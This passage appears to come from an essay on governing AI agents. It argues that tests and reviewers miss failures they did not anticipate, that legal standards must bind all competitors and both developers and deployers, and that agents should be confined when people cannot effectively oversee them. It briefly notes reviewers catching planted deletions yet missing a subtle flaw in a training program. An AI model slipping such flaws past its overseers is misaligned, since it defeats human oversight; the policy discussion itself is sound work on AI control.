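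Even a well-designed test covers only the kinds of failure that evaluators think of. Reviewers might catch every planted deletion and still miss a subtle flaw in a training program. A company that has to meet a demanding standard will lose business to rivals that don't, so the law would have to hold all competitors to it. The law would also need to cover both the developers of AI models and the businesses that build on them, because in Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak requirement on one can let the other do less.

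People may be unable to reach the minimum for some work, whatever tools they have. The deployer should then confine the agent to an environment where its mistakes do little damage, or keep it out of that work. If a government decides the benefits justify running the agent anyway, it should say openly that nobody is in effective control, rather than appoint someone to sign off on decisions they can't judge.
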